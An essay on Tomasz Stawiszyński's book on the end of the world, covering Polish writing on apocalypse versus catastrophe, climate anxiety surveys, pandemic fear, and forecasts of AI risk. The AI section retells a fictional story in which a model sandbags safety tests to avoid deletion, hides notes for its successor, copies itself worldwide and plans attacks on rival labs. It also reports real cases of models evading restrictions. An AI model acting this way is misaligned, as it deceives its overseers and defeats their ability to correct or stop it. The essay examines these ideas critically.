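# Tomasz Stawiszyński's "Co robić przed końcem świata" and apocalyptic thinking about catastrophe

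## The book, its author and the idea of the end of the world

*Co robić przed końcem świata* ("What to Do Before the End of the World") is a collection of essays that the Polish philosopher and broadcaster Tomasz Stawiszyński published in 2021. It is about living with the pandemic, climate anxiety (lasting fear or distress about climate change) and other dangers to civilisation. Several other Polish critics and essayists were writing about the end of the world around the same time. The idea is religious in origin, and people who talk about viruses or the climate often borrow its vocabulary without noticing how much of the religious thinking they adopt with it.

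### Stawiszyński's work

Stawiszyński works mostly for a general audience. He hosts *The Philosophers' Hour* on the talk-radio station TOK FM, makes a podcast called *Skądinąd* (roughly "From Elsewhere") and writes a regular column for *Tygodnik Powszechny*, a Catholic weekly based in Kraków. *Tomasz Stawiszyński*, a biographical note from Kraków's Conrad literary festival, also lists *Our Inner Conflicts*, a podcast he runs with Cveta Dimitrova.

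The first of his books listed in *Tomasz Stawiszyński*, a profile by Aspen Institute CE, the Central European branch of the Aspen Institute, is *Potyczki z Freudem* ("Skirmishes with Freud"), on the myths, temptations and pitfalls of psychotherapy. An older profile by the same institute dates it to 2013. *Co robić przed końcem świata* is listed next, and *Ucieczka od bezradności* ("Escape from Helplessness") must have followed soon after, since Boni (2021) reviewed it in the magazine *Książki* that same year. Then came *Reguły na czas chaosu* ("Rules for a Time of Chaos") and, in November 2024, *Powrót fatum* ("The Return of Fate"), another volume of essays, which the bookseller zakupywgodzine.pl lists at 352 pages.

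In order, the titles move from a quarrel with psychotherapy towards things that nobody controls. Titles are weak evidence, but the reception of the last book, *Powrót fatum*, suggests the same shift. *Chrześcijaństwo wraca?* (2024) ("Is Christianity Coming Back?"), a Kultura Liberalna podcast episode, took the book as its starting point. Jarosław Kuisz invited Stawiszyński and the philosopher Magdalena Środa to discuss whether the present suffers from a crisis of meaning, and whether Christianity still has a part to play or the time of religion has gone for good.

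The notices of the 2021 book offer much less. Aspen Institute CE gives only the title. Conrad Festival counts it among his best-sellers but gives no sales figures, and a festival has some reason to praise its guests. Neither names the publisher, lists the essays or identifies those that had already appeared in *Tygodnik Powszechny* or elsewhere. Neither gives Stawiszyński's answer to the question in his title. This account relies on such notices, not on the book's text, so anything below about what Stawiszyński thinks is an inference and is worded as one.

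Judging by its title, the book is probably about what to do in the time left before the end of the world, rather than how to prevent it. Stawiszyński may mean the title seriously, or he may be teasing people who always believe that the end is near. Either way, the title is about conduct, which suits a book on fear and responsibility. The book came out before ChatGPT, so its first readers would have associated "the end of the world" with the pandemic and climate change.

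### An end that reveals and judges

The word "apocalypse" comes from the Greek for an uncovering. In the religious tradition it means an end of the world in which the world's meaning is revealed and its people are judged. Bartos (2021), drawing on an encyclopedia, describes believers who expected God to intervene radically, beginning a just judgement with a global cataclysm. The standard examples are the Book of Daniel in the Old Testament and the Revelation of St John in the New. In both books, the purpose of the destruction is to bring about the judgement. Persecuted believers could learn from them that their suffering was part of a plan and that someone would right the wrongs done to them.

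In everyday speech, "apocalypse" has lost most of its other meanings and now refers to any total disaster. Such disasters have become a staple of entertainment. Witkowski (2020), in *O użyteczności końca świata* ("On the Usefulness of the End of the World"), finds the theme among gamers, survivalists, ecologists and millionaires, as well as on Netflix and in Marvel films. Overworked and overloaded with information, people either dread the end or daydream about it. Hardly anyone daydreams about gradual hardship, such as a slow rise in the price of bread, so part of the appeal of a total disaster must be that it would clear everything away at once.

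The older meaning survives, though. Czaja reports in *Pandemia i wirus apokalipsy* ("Pandemic and the Apocalypse Virus") that when the coronavirus reached Europe, many people took it to fulfil the prophecy in Revelation. Senior clergy and secular commentators also kept returning to apocalyptic rhetoric. Czaja urges readers to give up the naive habit of matching Revelation to events. He describes an apocalyptic narrative, a story that treats present troubles as signs of a final, all-deciding end. A speaker can tell such a story without believing in God, as long as they are convinced that everything has been leading up to the current trouble.

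Interest in the end of the world predates the pandemic. In 2019, the essayist Maciej Jakubowiak began *Ostatni ludzie* ("The Last People"), a book about how people invent the end of the world. In an interview with Ulysses, a maker of writing software, he explains why the old religious story of a world with a beginning and an end is so attractive, and why the climate crisis, though a massive challenge, does not mean doom.

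### Czapliński: disasters that settle nothing

In this Polish discussion, the literary historian Przemysław Czapliński states the difference between apocalypse and catastrophe most sharply. A catastrophe here means a disaster that does great and lasting harm but need not be final or carry any meaning. In *Końca świata nie będzie* ("There Will Be No End of the World"), Czapliński (2020) argues that people should expect such catastrophes, and that the apocalyptic tradition leaves them unable to understand what is happening.

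Czapliński compares what each event does to people. A Last Judgement gives life on Earth a meaningful end and then divides the dead absolutely, by moral worth. What he calls the post-apocalypse is a series of catastrophes that divide the living regardless of merit. He expects worse things to happen in the global South than in the North, more children to die than adults, women to suffer far more harm than men, and the poor to lose a larger share of what they have than the rich. (He puts the harm to women at ten times the harm to men, but he gives no source and asks readers to imagine it, so the figure is best taken as an illustration.) The disasters follow one another without a last scene or anyone to explain what they meant, and the survivors carry their losses and old quarrels from each one into the next.

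Czapliński thinks that no end of the world means something worse than an end, although the essay's title could sound reassuring. He expects chronic uncertainty about basic goods, about whether people can still cooperate and about whether public services will work. He asks whether people will help or distrust each other when water, electricity, food and medicine run short. He concludes that the climate crisis, whatever form it takes, will above all test society's capacity to organise itself and the institutions of the state.

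To explore this, Czapliński reads a dozen recent Polish works, nearly all of them dystopian novels, published between 2016 and 2019. Their writers project today's social relations into a future crisis to show the consequences. He instead examines how relations between people change the size of the disaster. In some of the books, the crisis overwhelms society and the state. In others, a plan for mastering it leads to a permanent state of emergency in what is still called a democracy, or democracy gives way to dictatorship. He assumes from the start that the weaker the social bonds, the more destructive the climate crisis will be. That is plausible, but he cannot test it with novels, because novelists decide how their disasters turn out.

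The novels can show how people behave when they insist on finding a message in a disaster. Ziemowit Szczerek's *Siwy dym* ("Grey Smoke", 2017) takes place in a Europe that has fallen apart, with Poland split among warlords. A mysterious smoke appears, and people take it almost religiously, as a summons to find their place in history. On Czapliński's reading, they treat nature as a letter from beyond, addressed to human beings and concerned only with them. So nobody investigates the smoke, though it might be smog, a radioactive cloud or a result of acid rain, each of which would call for a different response. Meanwhile the leaders accept ruin as a necessary stage on the way to a sovereign state, which they never achieve.

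Jacek Dehnel's *Ale z naszymi umarłymi* ("But with Our Dead", 2019) comes even closer to the Last Judgement, because the dead climb out of their graves all over Poland. Catholics see them as a sign of God's blessing on the nation, the left sees them as an excluded class, and a professor of anthropology goes on television to call them the return of repressed material. Czapliński treats these competing explanations as a struggle for power, because whoever decides what the dead mean gains a hold over the living. The dead first bite foreigners, turning them into Poles, and then devour everybody. Czapliński stresses the satire on nationalism, but the book also seems to be a parody of the biblical scene, in which the dead rise and nobody is judged.

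He also criticizes the novel's liberal heroes. They stick with jobs and institutions they dislike because they fear any change might harm them, and they quiet that fear by imagining that the worse sort of people live somewhere in the provinces. So a society can fail to prepare for a disaster even if no one in it believes in prophecy.

### Where existential risk fits

Existential risk, a third idea in public debate, fits neither side of Czapliński's contrast between apocalypse and catastrophe. This is the risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's prospects. Such an event would be final, like the apocalypse, but it need not mean anything, just as a catastrophe need not. If a large enough asteroid killed everyone, human history would end without any revelation. The poor might well die sooner than the rich, as Czapliński would expect, but the rich would die too, and no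 one would be saved for being good.

The definition of an existential catastrophe includes extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a worldwide tyranny with no way out. The dictatorships in Czapliński's novels resemble the last case, but a dictatorship in one country can fall, and people elsewhere can outlive it. Permanence separates an existential catastrophe from an extremely bad one, and it is the hardest thing to establish in advance.

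The other important word is "risk". Someone who speaks of a risk is making a claim about probability, whereas believers in a prophecy await an event they believe was promised. One can ask how large the probability is, what the estimate is based on and what would lower it. A person can think extinction very unlikely this century and still think that reducing its probability is worth a good deal of effort.

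This limits how widely Czapliński's title applies. The claim that there will be no end of the world may be a good forecast of how a warming climate will affect Poland. Extending it to every danger that humanity faces would require evidence about asteroids, pathogens, weapons and much else, which a reading of a dozen literary works cannot supply. Czapliński does not attempt this. He argues against the expectation of an ending that makes sense, and a meaningless ending is outside his subject.

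Confusing catastrophe, existential risk and apocalypse causes two problems. If people hear "catastrophe" and think "apocalypse", they may stop caring about details, such as which district loses its water first, because details hardly matter when everything is about to end. If they hear "existential risk" and think "apocalypse", they may dismiss it too quickly as a modern form of religion. A warning's resemblance to Revelation can help explain why it attracts followers, and it is a fair reason to examine the evidence more closely, since people have readily believed such stories before, but it doesn't affect whether an asteroid, for example, will hit the Earth.

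No notice of the 2021 book attributes a distinction like Czapliński's to Stawiszyński. The 2024 discussion of *Powrót fatum* suggests that he is interested in the loss of religious meaning, which is one half of Czapliński's contrast, but the topics came from the programme and the discussion was about a later book. The distinction still matters because the answer to the question in his title depends on what "the end of the world" means. If it means a Last Judgement, people should repent. If it means Czapliński's series of unequal disasters, they should do more routine work on water supplies, clinics and trust between neighbours, with no obvious finishing date. If it means an existential risk, the most urgent task is to prevent it, which the title leaves out.

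## The pandemic and climate change: fear and responsibility

The pandemic and climate change frighten people in different ways and leave them with different things to do. A virus can infect someone within days, and that person can then pass it on or take care not to. The climate changes over decades, and one household's emissions make no visible difference. The notices of *Co robić przed końcem świata* do not give its arguments about either, so the nearest substitute is an interview about violence that Stawiszyński gave five years after the book came out.

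### Fear in the pandemic

In Rzeczpospolita's *Zdążyliśmy już zapomnieć, czym jest wojna. W najbliższym czasie może się rozprzestrzenić* (2026) ("We Have Already Forgotten What War Is. It May Soon Spread"), the journalist Daria Chibner asks why people find it so hard to believe that they live in one of the safest periods in history. Stawiszyński says the most obvious answer is the concentration of material that the media deliver. Someone who watches the same event dozens or even thousands of times in a short period will judge their own safety differently. He also thinks that violence has become a symbol of agency, because a violent person imposes rules and gets things done, which many people feel unable to do.

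Part of Stawiszyński's argument about violence extends easily to the pandemic, though this is an inference. In the spring of 2020, people shut in at home repeatedly saw the same footage of hospital wards and could do very little about it. If he is right that repetition and helplessness make the fear of violence worse, they probably made the fear of the virus worse too.

However, his explanation only covers fear that exceeds the danger, and early in an epidemic people may fear too little. If cases double every three days, a hundred cases, which hardly anyone would notice in a large country, become about a hundred thousand in a month. A long record of safety is almost no evidence about a new pathogen, so Chibner's point about history would have given people little reason for calm in February 2020. Some people who watched too much television may have had a more sensible level of fear than calmer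 people did.

Fear can also do damage when people act reasonably. In the introduction to a book published in Polish by Krytyka Polityczna (2026), the Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek tells a story from socialist Yugoslavia. A rumour spread that the shops were short of toilet paper. The authorities replied, truthfully, that there was plenty, and most people believed them. But many shoppers reasoned that others might take the rumour seriously and start hoarding, so they bought a few extra rolls themselves, which emptied the shelves. Shoppers in many countries did much the same in March 2020.

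The hoarding shows what people can be responsible for in an epidemic. No single shopper caused the shortage, and each had a decent reason for buying, yet together they left no paper for whoever came last. Infection works similarly, except that one person's conduct can matter much more. Someone who stays home with a cough may break a chain of infection that would have reached hundreds of people. Believing that the virus fulfilled a prophecy did not help anyone decide whether to visit an elderly parent. Governments also have duties, including not exploiting the fear. A government that tells people they can beat the virus only if they stand united may soon demand the same unity on unrelated matters.

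### Climate anxiety among young people

In 2021, the year the book came out, Caroline Hickman and colleagues published in *The Lancet Planetary Health* the best-known survey of climate anxiety. They asked 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 what they thought and felt about climate change and their governments' response to it. The respondents lived in Australia, Brazil, Finland, France, India, Nigeria, the Philippines, Portugal, the United Kingdom and the United States. The survey figures below come from three later papers, *International Conference on Population and Development Programme of Action and climate action*, *Hope and Fear* and *Investigating perspectives and emotions on climate change among children and adolescents*.

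| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| At least moderately worried about climate change | 84% |
| People have failed to take care of the planet | 83% |
| The future is frightening | 75% |
| Very or extremely worried about climate change | 59% |
| They won't have the same opportunities as their parents | 55% |
| Their feelings about climate change harm their daily life | more than 45% |
| Hesitant to have children because of climate change | 39% |

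Nearly two-thirds also believed their governments had failed to protect them, according to *Children's Coping in Disasters*. Respondents who rated their government's response as inadequate and felt betrayed by it tended to be more anxious.

The percentages depend partly on how the question is worded. *Scoping review*, a 2026 survey of the research on young people, compares Hickman's results with a study of 32 countries by Ogunbode and colleagues, in which 46% of participants were very or extremely worried but only 28% were very or extremely anxious. A headline about climate anxiety could use either figure. In both studies the levels were higher in poorer countries, in the global South and in places that climate change affects more directly. But researchers have done few studies in the countries that seem to worry most, such as the Philippines and India, so an average from richer countries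 is not a reliable figure for the world's youth.

Place and date may matter too. Children interviewed on San Cristóbal, one of the Galápagos islands, often expressed fatalism and frustration at their helplessness. In a 2009 Swedish survey of 350 children and young adults, 70% of the children worried little or not at all, and adolescents and young adults rarely expressed fatalism. The two studies are thirteen years apart, and San Cristóbal is famous for its natural environment, so it is hard to say whether age, place or time explains the difference.

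None of these surveys can establish what causes what. Government inaction may frighten young people, but frightened people may also judge their governments more harshly, and a politically engaged family might encourage both the fear and the harsh judgement. The question about daily life also relies on respondents to work out the cause themselves. A student who sleeps badly for several reasons may blame climate change because the questionnaire is about it.

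### Action or withdrawal

Whether this fear is useful depends on what people do with it. *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents*, a 2025 paper, describes research showing that intense anxiety can leave people too distressed to act, which psychologists call eco-paralysis. It also describes a growing number of studies finding that climate anxiety often prompts people to get involved, and the anxiety seems most useful alongside hope and ways of coping. The paper treats some climate anxiety as a natural response to ecological loss, not a sign of mental illness.

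The direction of cause is again unclear in *Hope, Coping and Eco-Anxiety*, a 2022 study of 46 young Australians. Participants in the "member" group scored an average of 3.76 out of 4 for how often they felt worried, against 2.76 for non-members. Worry may lead people to join groups, but members probably also hear a lot more about what there is to worry about. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to follow people from before they joined, or change their level of worry in an experiment and see what they did next.

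Research that follows people over time has at least shown that climate distress can last. *Estimating the impacts of climate distress amongst an Australian youth population* reports an average distress score of 18.77 at the start and 18.19 a year later. That change is negligible given the standard deviation of about 10, though individuals' scores may still have risen or fallen. The young people felt "powerless" more strongly than "scared" or "hopeless". About 91% were worried about the effects of climate change, and 71.5% did not believe that their own actions were making a difference. If the same people answered both questions, at least 62% of them fell into both groups.

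That combination looks more dangerous than fear alone, and it is close to the lack of agency that Stawiszyński described in the interview. He put helplessness in the title of a later book, so the subject evidently matters to him, but this doesn't show that he has a theory of climate anxiety.

According to *Children's Coping in Disasters*, some children cope with such feelings by taking action or looking for information, and others by avoiding the subject or playing it down. Léger-Goodes and colleagues add coping through meaning, in which a child accepts that the problem is real but learns to see it more hopefully. An apocalyptic narrative might offer a similar comfort, but it could also take away hope if it has only one possible ending.

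### Anders: living in the end time

The German philosopher Günther Anders thought that people were not nearly frightened enough. Mościcki (2020), in *Apokalipsa Teraz!* ("Apocalypse Now!"), explains his argument and extends it to the climate. For Anders, the human situation changed in August 1945, when the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Before then, people knew that every individual would die, but they had no reason to ask whether the species would. Since then, human beings have been able to destroy themselves within minutes. They can't lose that ability, so the threat is permanent.

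Anders therefore distinguishes the "end time", the period since 1945 in which humanity could end at any moment, from the "end of time", which would be the destruction itself. The end time could last indefinitely, and the most anyone can achieve is to prolong it. Peace is then no longer one historical condition among others, because history may not continue without it.

In the traditional apocalypse, the Kingdom of God follows the destruction, so believers have some reason to look forward to the end. Anders writes instead of a "naked apocalypse", an apocalypse without a Kingdom, which leads to nothing and gives him no such reason. People today would call it an existential risk. He considers himself apocalyptic in the sense that he believes the end is possible, but also an enemy of the apocalypse because he fights it.

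Fear is supposed to turn this belief into action. Anders thought that a nuclear catastrophe was too large for people to take in, just as some stimuli are too faint for them to notice, so someone has to make them feel it. In 1986, after the Chernobyl accident, he happily accepted the label of professional panic-monger and accused those who are "afraid to be afraid" of blinding their neighbours. He also wanted people to treat future generations as neighbours. Nuclear tests affect those generations, so they belong to the present too, and people owe them the same consideration they owe anyone next door. He called this an "international of generations".

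Anders saw that his argument could also discourage people. He argued that humanity has become all-powerful in a purely negative sense, because it can destroy everything, but also completely powerless, because annihilation could come at any moment. Calling people completely powerless seems too strong. The knowledge of how to build a bomb may be permanent, but the nuclear powers have far fewer warheads today than in the mid-1980s, so governments may still be able to reduce a danger that nobody can abolish.

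Mościcki thinks climate change makes the predicament worse. A nuclear war starts when someone decides to start it, whereas modern economies burn fossil fuels routinely. He compares this to a compulsive tic, as if people kept dropping atomic bombs without being able to stop. As a remedy he proposes a kind of deactivation, an idea he takes from the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben's reading of St Paul. Societies organised around permanent growth would have to learn to leave things undone. Mościcki calls this the last hope, but a very faint one that may already be out of date.

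Part of the gloom in Mościcki's essay comes from a shift in what he predicts. He quotes the climate researcher Kevin Anderson, who expected warming of more than four degrees by 2100 if emissions stayed at their current level, and thought this incompatible with any organised, just and civilised global community. That would be a terrible catastrophe, but people could survive it, though many would live badly. Later in the essay, Mościcki describes the present age as the time remaining before human life on Earth ends for good. Anderson's warning doesn't support that claim, and the difference matters to anyone deciding whether there is still something to save.

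### Žižek: five minutes past midnight

Žižek advises giving up the idea that there is still time. People have heard for years that it is five minutes to midnight, and each warning lets them think they can start acting tomorrow. He suggests they may be able to prevent a catastrophe only by assuming that it has already happened.

Žižek takes the method from the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy. He uses two French words for the future, *futur* for the continuation of what is already under way and *avenir* for something new that breaks with it. If nobody intervenes, he thinks, the *futur* leads to a fixed point such as nuclear war or ecological collapse. He proposes that people treat that point as their fate, imagine looking back from after it to see what they could have done ("if only we had done this, it would not have happened"), and then do it in the present.

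The argument is odd, because anyone who really believed the catastrophe was certain would have no reason to take the last step. Žižek answers that two necessities overlap: the catastrophe is bound to happen, and people are bound to act to prevent it. Only afterwards will one of them turn out to have been inevitable. If war breaks out, everyone will see the years before it as leading inevitably to war, and if it does not, they will see a string of narrow escapes. This is a shrewd remark about how people write history, but a past that looks inevitable in hindsight may not have been inevitable at the time, and someone deciding what to do needs to know what is still open.

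Dupuy's method works better as an exercise of the imagination. Before a project begins, planners sometimes ask everyone to suppose that it has failed and to explain why, because people find it easier to name the causes of a failure they picture as real. They don't have to believe that the project will fail. A city could use Dupuy's method in the same way to find the weak point in its flood defences, without any doctrine of overlapping necessities.

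Žižek's historical evidence is thin. He recalls Cold War pessimists such as Alexander Solzhenitsyn and Cornelius Castoriadis, who thought the West had already lost to communism, and claims their attitude did more than anything else to bring communism down. He doesn't show that their gloom moved anyone to act, and the Soviet Union had many other problems.

Mościcki compares people today to the inhabitants of Nineveh, who watched with incomprehension or contempt as Noah built his ark, but this mixes up two biblical stories. Nineveh belongs to the Book of Jonah, which is a better example because it shows why a warning that works will often look like a false alarm afterwards. The prophet announces that the city will fall in forty days, the people believe him and repent, and God spares them. Jonah is furious because his prophecy has not come true.

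### The objection from resignation

Talk of an inevitable end may make people give up. In *Eko być…*, on a Polish Catholic website, Sołowiej (2026) asks what good individuals' small, everyday choices are if catastrophe is inevitable.

Anders could answer that he called the end possible, never inevitable, and that he wanted people to fight it. That is a good answer about the bomb, but Mościcki would find it harder to give because, in his account, the climate catastrophe has already begun and people no longer control the processes they set off.

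Žižek also considers the worry that predicting a disaster might bring it about, as happened with the toilet paper rumour. He replies that the rumour was false at the start, whereas the world really is sliding towards catastrophe. He thinks the real problem is a kind of self-sabotage in which people talk about the threat endlessly in order to do nothing about it. This doesn't fully answer the worry, since a real danger can still grow because people expect it. War is on Žižek's list of fixed points, and states convinced that a war is coming may arm themselves and strike first. Belief in climate doom might add to warming indirectly, by persuading voters that cutting emissions is a waste of money.

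Przekrój's *Against Apocalypse*, a Polish essay, has a simpler reply, which also seems the strongest. It argues that the Earth is already burning and people are dying, so it is too late to avoid the catastrophe, but people can still limit its extent and reduce the suffering. Survival, on this view, depends on cooperation. This is close to Czapliński's picture of repeated, unequal disasters, and it suits the climate because warming is a matter of degree, and every fraction of a degree avoided spares someone harm. Sołowiej's small choices still do very little on their own, but they no longer have to save the world to be worth making, and they count for more as part of a collective effort.

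The philosopher Andrzej Szahaj goes further in Rzeczpospolita's *Kryzysy psychiczne mają wiele przyczyn. Ale ta podstawowa jest ignorowana* (2026) ("Mental Crises Have Many Causes. But the Basic One Is Ignored"). He believes that a lack of meaning underlies much of today's mental distress, often without sufferers or their therapists realising it, and that the fight against climate catastrophe could supply that meaning. For some people it probably could, but someone who needs the struggle for its meaning may be reluctant to hear that part of the problem is solved, or that a dull measure such as insulating houses would do more good than a heroic one.

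Meanwhile, the share of Poles who consider the state of the Earth serious and in need of immediate action fell from 78% in 2019 to 60% in 2026, Hołdys (2026) reports in *Zła pogoda dla klimatu* ("Bad Weather for the Climate"). He asks whether the first step should be to drop the word "catastrophe", or perhaps even "climate", "environment" and "science". The decline alone cannot show that the vocabulary is to blame, because in those seven years Poles also lived through a pandemic, the war in neighbouring Ukraine and a steep rise in prices, any of which could have made them less concerned about the climate.

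The interview and the notices of his book include no comment by Stawiszyński on Anders or Žižek. Stawiszyński uses looped coverage to explain why people feel less safe than they are, whereas Anders complains that they feel too safe. Both could be right, since people may be too afraid of some dangers and not afraid enough of others. Television can repeat a shooting a thousand times in a week, but it has no footage of a nuclear war that hasn't happened, and a rise in the average temperature is dull to watch.

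## Artificial intelligence: what the book implies for public talk of risk

The notices of *Co robić przed końcem świata* do not mention artificial intelligence, so it is unclear whether the book discusses it. A Polish essayist could have raised the subject in 2021, as the novelist Jacek Dukaj did that December in *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2021) ("Artificial Intelligence"), where he asks whether helpful machines will end human agency.

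Stawiszyński has a radio programme, a podcast and a column, so he has probably talked about AI since ChatGPT appeared, but none of the notices of his work reports his view. The closest is the bookseller zakupywgodzine.pl's advertising copy for *Powrót fatum*, which describes the book as being about whether people are masters of their own destiny or subject to higher powers, and as encouraging readers to think about what is inevitable and what they can change. That question applies well to AI, because people who warn about it disagree over how much anyone can still change. This link between Stawiszyński and AI is an inference, as are all the others made here.

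### Three Polish forecasts

Jakub Growiec studies economic growth at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics. His academic chapter, *Sztuczna inteligencja i wzrost gospodarczy w perspektywie technologicznej osobliwości* (2025) ("Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth in the Perspective of the Technological Singularity"), also discusses whether an advanced AI's goals would fit humanity's long-term wellbeing. He has been much blunter when writing for a wider audience. *Najlepszy z możliwych światów* (2025) ("The Best of All Possible Worlds") opens with a page of argument, then tells a story about how AI might soon destroy humanity. He titled an essay from the following month *Apokalipsa jest blisko* ("The Apocalypse Is Near").

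In *Sztuczna inteligencja*, a reprint of the 2021 essay, Dukaj (2022) expects no disaster. The journalists Estera Flieger and Michał Płociński discuss the end of civilisation in Rzeczpospolita's podcast episode *AI zmienia człowieka na zawsze. Czy cywilizacja, jaką znamy, właśnie się kończy?* (2026) ("AI Is Changing Humanity Forever. Is Civilisation as We Know It Ending?").

| | Growiec | Dukaj | Rzeczpospolita (introduction to the episode) |
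|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | AI takes power from people, then kills everyone | People stop deciding for themselves because AI decides better | AI slips out of human control |
| When | In a few years to a dozen or so | In two or three generations | No date |
| Who could prevent it | AI companies, or governments that order a pause | Nobody in particular | "Us", by wanting AI less |
| What the audience should do | Take the danger seriously while there is time to stop it | Nothing | Nothing specific |

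### Growiec: the argument and the story

Growiec argues that nobody understands or can control what goes on inside modern neural networks, yet they keep improving in line with scaling laws, the regular gains that come from making models bigger and training them on more data. On 17 February 2025, the median forecast on the prediction website Metaculus was that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive in early 2030. Growiec describes AGI as cleverer than a human being and better at getting things done. He cites an estimate by Davidson (2023) that superintelligence might follow about three years later, which would be around 2033. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability in practically every task, though Growiec compares it with all of humanity put together.

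The next link is misalignment, when an AI system pursues aims its makers or users did not intend. Growiec points out that nobody can guarantee that AGI would act for humanity's long-term good, and nobody knows whether the problem has a solution. He concludes that people would very probably lose control of AGI, and that this would very probably put humanity's existence at risk.

He puts no numbers on those last two steps, but the risk of extinction depends heavily on them because their probabilities multiply. If AGI arrives, a 90% chance of losing control and then a 90% chance that this kills everyone would make the risk of extinction 81%. With 50% and 30%, it would be 15%. A 15% chance of extinction would still justify enormous efforts at prevention, but someone who believed that figure should expect humanity to survive.

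The weakest step in the argument is from "nobody can guarantee it" to "very probably not". A surgeon can't guarantee that an operation will succeed either, whether the chance of failure is 1% or 60%. To justify a high probability that things will go wrong, Growiec needs a positive reason to expect that, and the story offers one.

It opens at a fictional version of OpenAI, where an employee called Lee worries that the company's models have their own preferences and increasingly act on them. A colleague agrees that Lee could email management or make an appointment. Meanwhile the new model, OnionAI, leaves hidden notes for its next version. It must deliberately give some wrong answers so that no safety test rates it as a critical danger, because the company might stop training and delete a model with that rating. It must also behave as if it were still in training until it is certain that training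 has finished. When a tester tells it to persuade someone to pay $100 into an unknown account, it refuses on ethical grounds.

Some staff notice that the model did suspiciously badly on tests of dangerous abilities, given how clever it is. The managers hear this on a Wednesday, promise to think it over and approve the release on Friday. OnionAI copies itself to 1,442 places in 112 countries, plans attacks on rival laboratories that will be blamed on a company in Shanghai, and starts taking over the training of its successor. Meanwhile, its users see a polite offer of help, journalists are thrilled and share prices go up.

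The story shows why a good test result can mean very little, though, like the novels Czapliński reads, it is not evidence about the future. Suppose testers think a model is equally likely to be honest or deceptive, and honest models pass 95% of the time. If deceptive models also pass 95% of the time, because they can tell when they are being tested, a pass doesn't change the odds. If only 20% of deceptive models pass, a pass lowers the chance of deception to about 17%. The value of a pass therefore depends heavily on how often the tests catch deceptive models, which researchers can study by training a model to deceive and seeing whether their colleagues find out.

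One of the employees distrusts OnionAI for being "too nice for one so clever". As a general rule, this would make the forecast impossible to refute, because every sign of good behaviour would count as a sign of guilt. Growiec's own argument is more open to refutation. An alignment method that demonstrably kept working as models became more capable would count against it, and so would a long stall in their progress. If 2031 begins without AGI, that alone will not refute him, because a median forecast leaves half the probability for later.

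This is a claim about existential risk, not an apocalypse in the religious sense, despite the title of the March essay. Growiec says that people treat the end of humanity as science fiction, as part of the very distant future or as something they can't influence. He says this calms them but may prove a fatal mistake. He insists that there is still time to prevent humanity's end.

He is less definite about who should do the stopping. Lee mentions campaigners who want the president to order a pause, thinks a worldwide order would be best, and wonders whether the United States and China could at least make a deal, since the Americans and the Soviets managed to talk during the Cold War. The colleague replies that this could happen only in some parallel universe, and that nobody can stop the train. This is the most convincing part of the story, because if everyone at every laboratory thinks the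 race is unstoppable, they will all keep racing and so help to make it unstoppable.

### Dukaj: an end that nobody minds

Dukaj thinks artificial intelligence, by which he means the gradual transfer of reasoning out of human heads, is much older than computers. Language let people work on symbols before acting on the world. Writing let the symbols exist apart from any speaker, so someone could follow written instructions without understanding them. Machines then took over following the instructions. Now the symbols include a model of the human being. People are largely opaque to themselves, but others can use patterns in the data to predict and steer them. Knowing about a pattern doesn't give a person the power to change it.

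People give in because the advice is good, not because of a conspiracy, and anyone who refuses it does so out of spite and to their own harm. If an AI's choice of job or partner really is better than any the person could make alone, free will is reduced to the freedom to make mistakes. Dukaj expects that after two or three generations people will follow such advice by reflex, as drivers already follow Google Maps. He thinks they will protect their pride by feeling free in small things, such as which football club to support, or by identifying with film heroes who change the world single-handedly, though AI will later write the films too.

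He supports this with a sketch of history and some familiar examples, which is fair enough for a short essay. But the argument depends too much on the word "better". The best route to the airport is usually the fastest one, but there is no agreed way to measure how good a marriage is. And if someone cares about running their own life, a decision that ignores this is not better for them, however healthy and rich it makes them.

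One of his own examples also counts against his claim that AI is not a malicious machine and really does people good. He describes firms that collect data on their customers to make entertainment as absorbing as possible, and he expects the stories to become more addictive. This benefits the firms, but it may not benefit the customers.

Part of Dukaj's forecast would look wrong if people with excellent artificial advisers still overruled them on important matters forty years from now. His prediction that future generations won't feel the loss of agency, because their values will have changed along with the technology, is much harder to check. If those generations were content, that would fit his prediction just as well as the view that they had lost nothing worth keeping. He seems to recognize this, since he finishes by asking what people would be losing.

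In one respect, Dukaj's essay is closer to an apocalyptic narrative than Growiec's story is. He describes everything since the invention of language as leading to this point, and he calls the outcome inevitable. But the essay has no final scene, because by then nobody would recognise it as an ending. Dukaj writes that only very strong artificial pressure could make people act against their taste for comfort, and he doesn't suggest who might apply it.

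### "When" without a date

The *Rzeczpospolita* episode is headlined with the claim that AI will end our civilisation. According to its calmer introduction, AI will make life much easier but will also change work, culture, relationships and democracy beyond recognition. These are different claims. Printing and electricity also changed most of those things, and one could say that each ended civilisation as people then knew it.

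According to Płociński, the question is no longer whether AI will slip out of human control, but when. He gives examples of models that took unauthorised actions during tests, tried to get round restrictions or hid their intentions. These examples are better evidence than a story because they concern real systems. But they show that models sometimes do these things, and he concludes that a loss of control is certain. To draw that conclusion from the examples, a listener would need to know how often this happens, whether developers can stop it and what "slip out" covers. A model that sends one forbidden message has escaped control in a sense, but it is hardly comparable to a model that nobody can switch off. Someone who says "when" without giving a date is also very unlikely to be proved wrong, since in any given year they can answer "not yet".

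Flieger and Płociński see the greatest danger in "our" boundless desire to develop the technology, rather than in the technology itself. It's hard to know what to do with this, because only a few companies train the most capable models and most listeners have never decided anything about them. Stawiszyński might worry about a format in which listeners hear one alarming example after another and are then told that the outcome is settled. This too is an inference, based on what he said about repeated coverage and agency in the interview about violence.

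### A claim to check and duties to assign

People can also discuss the danger without forecasting an end. Suppose an AI company says that, as of this month, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models is low. Outside evaluators could test the models, read the company's evidence and decide whether they agree. They might agree only because the models are not yet capable enough to do such harm, and still doubt that the company's safeguards would work on a more capable model.

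These imagined evaluators could share Growiec's worry about tests that a dangerous model could pass, but they would apply it only to one company's models at one date. People could also tell from the evaluators' reason when the verdict goes out of date. If the risk is low because the models are limited, it may no longer be low once they improve. The public would still have to take some of this on trust if the company kept part of its evidence secret.

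A proposal can be just as specific about duties. For example, a law could require AI companies to submit their most capable models to outside testing, let a regulator block risky training, and make a company wait two months before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

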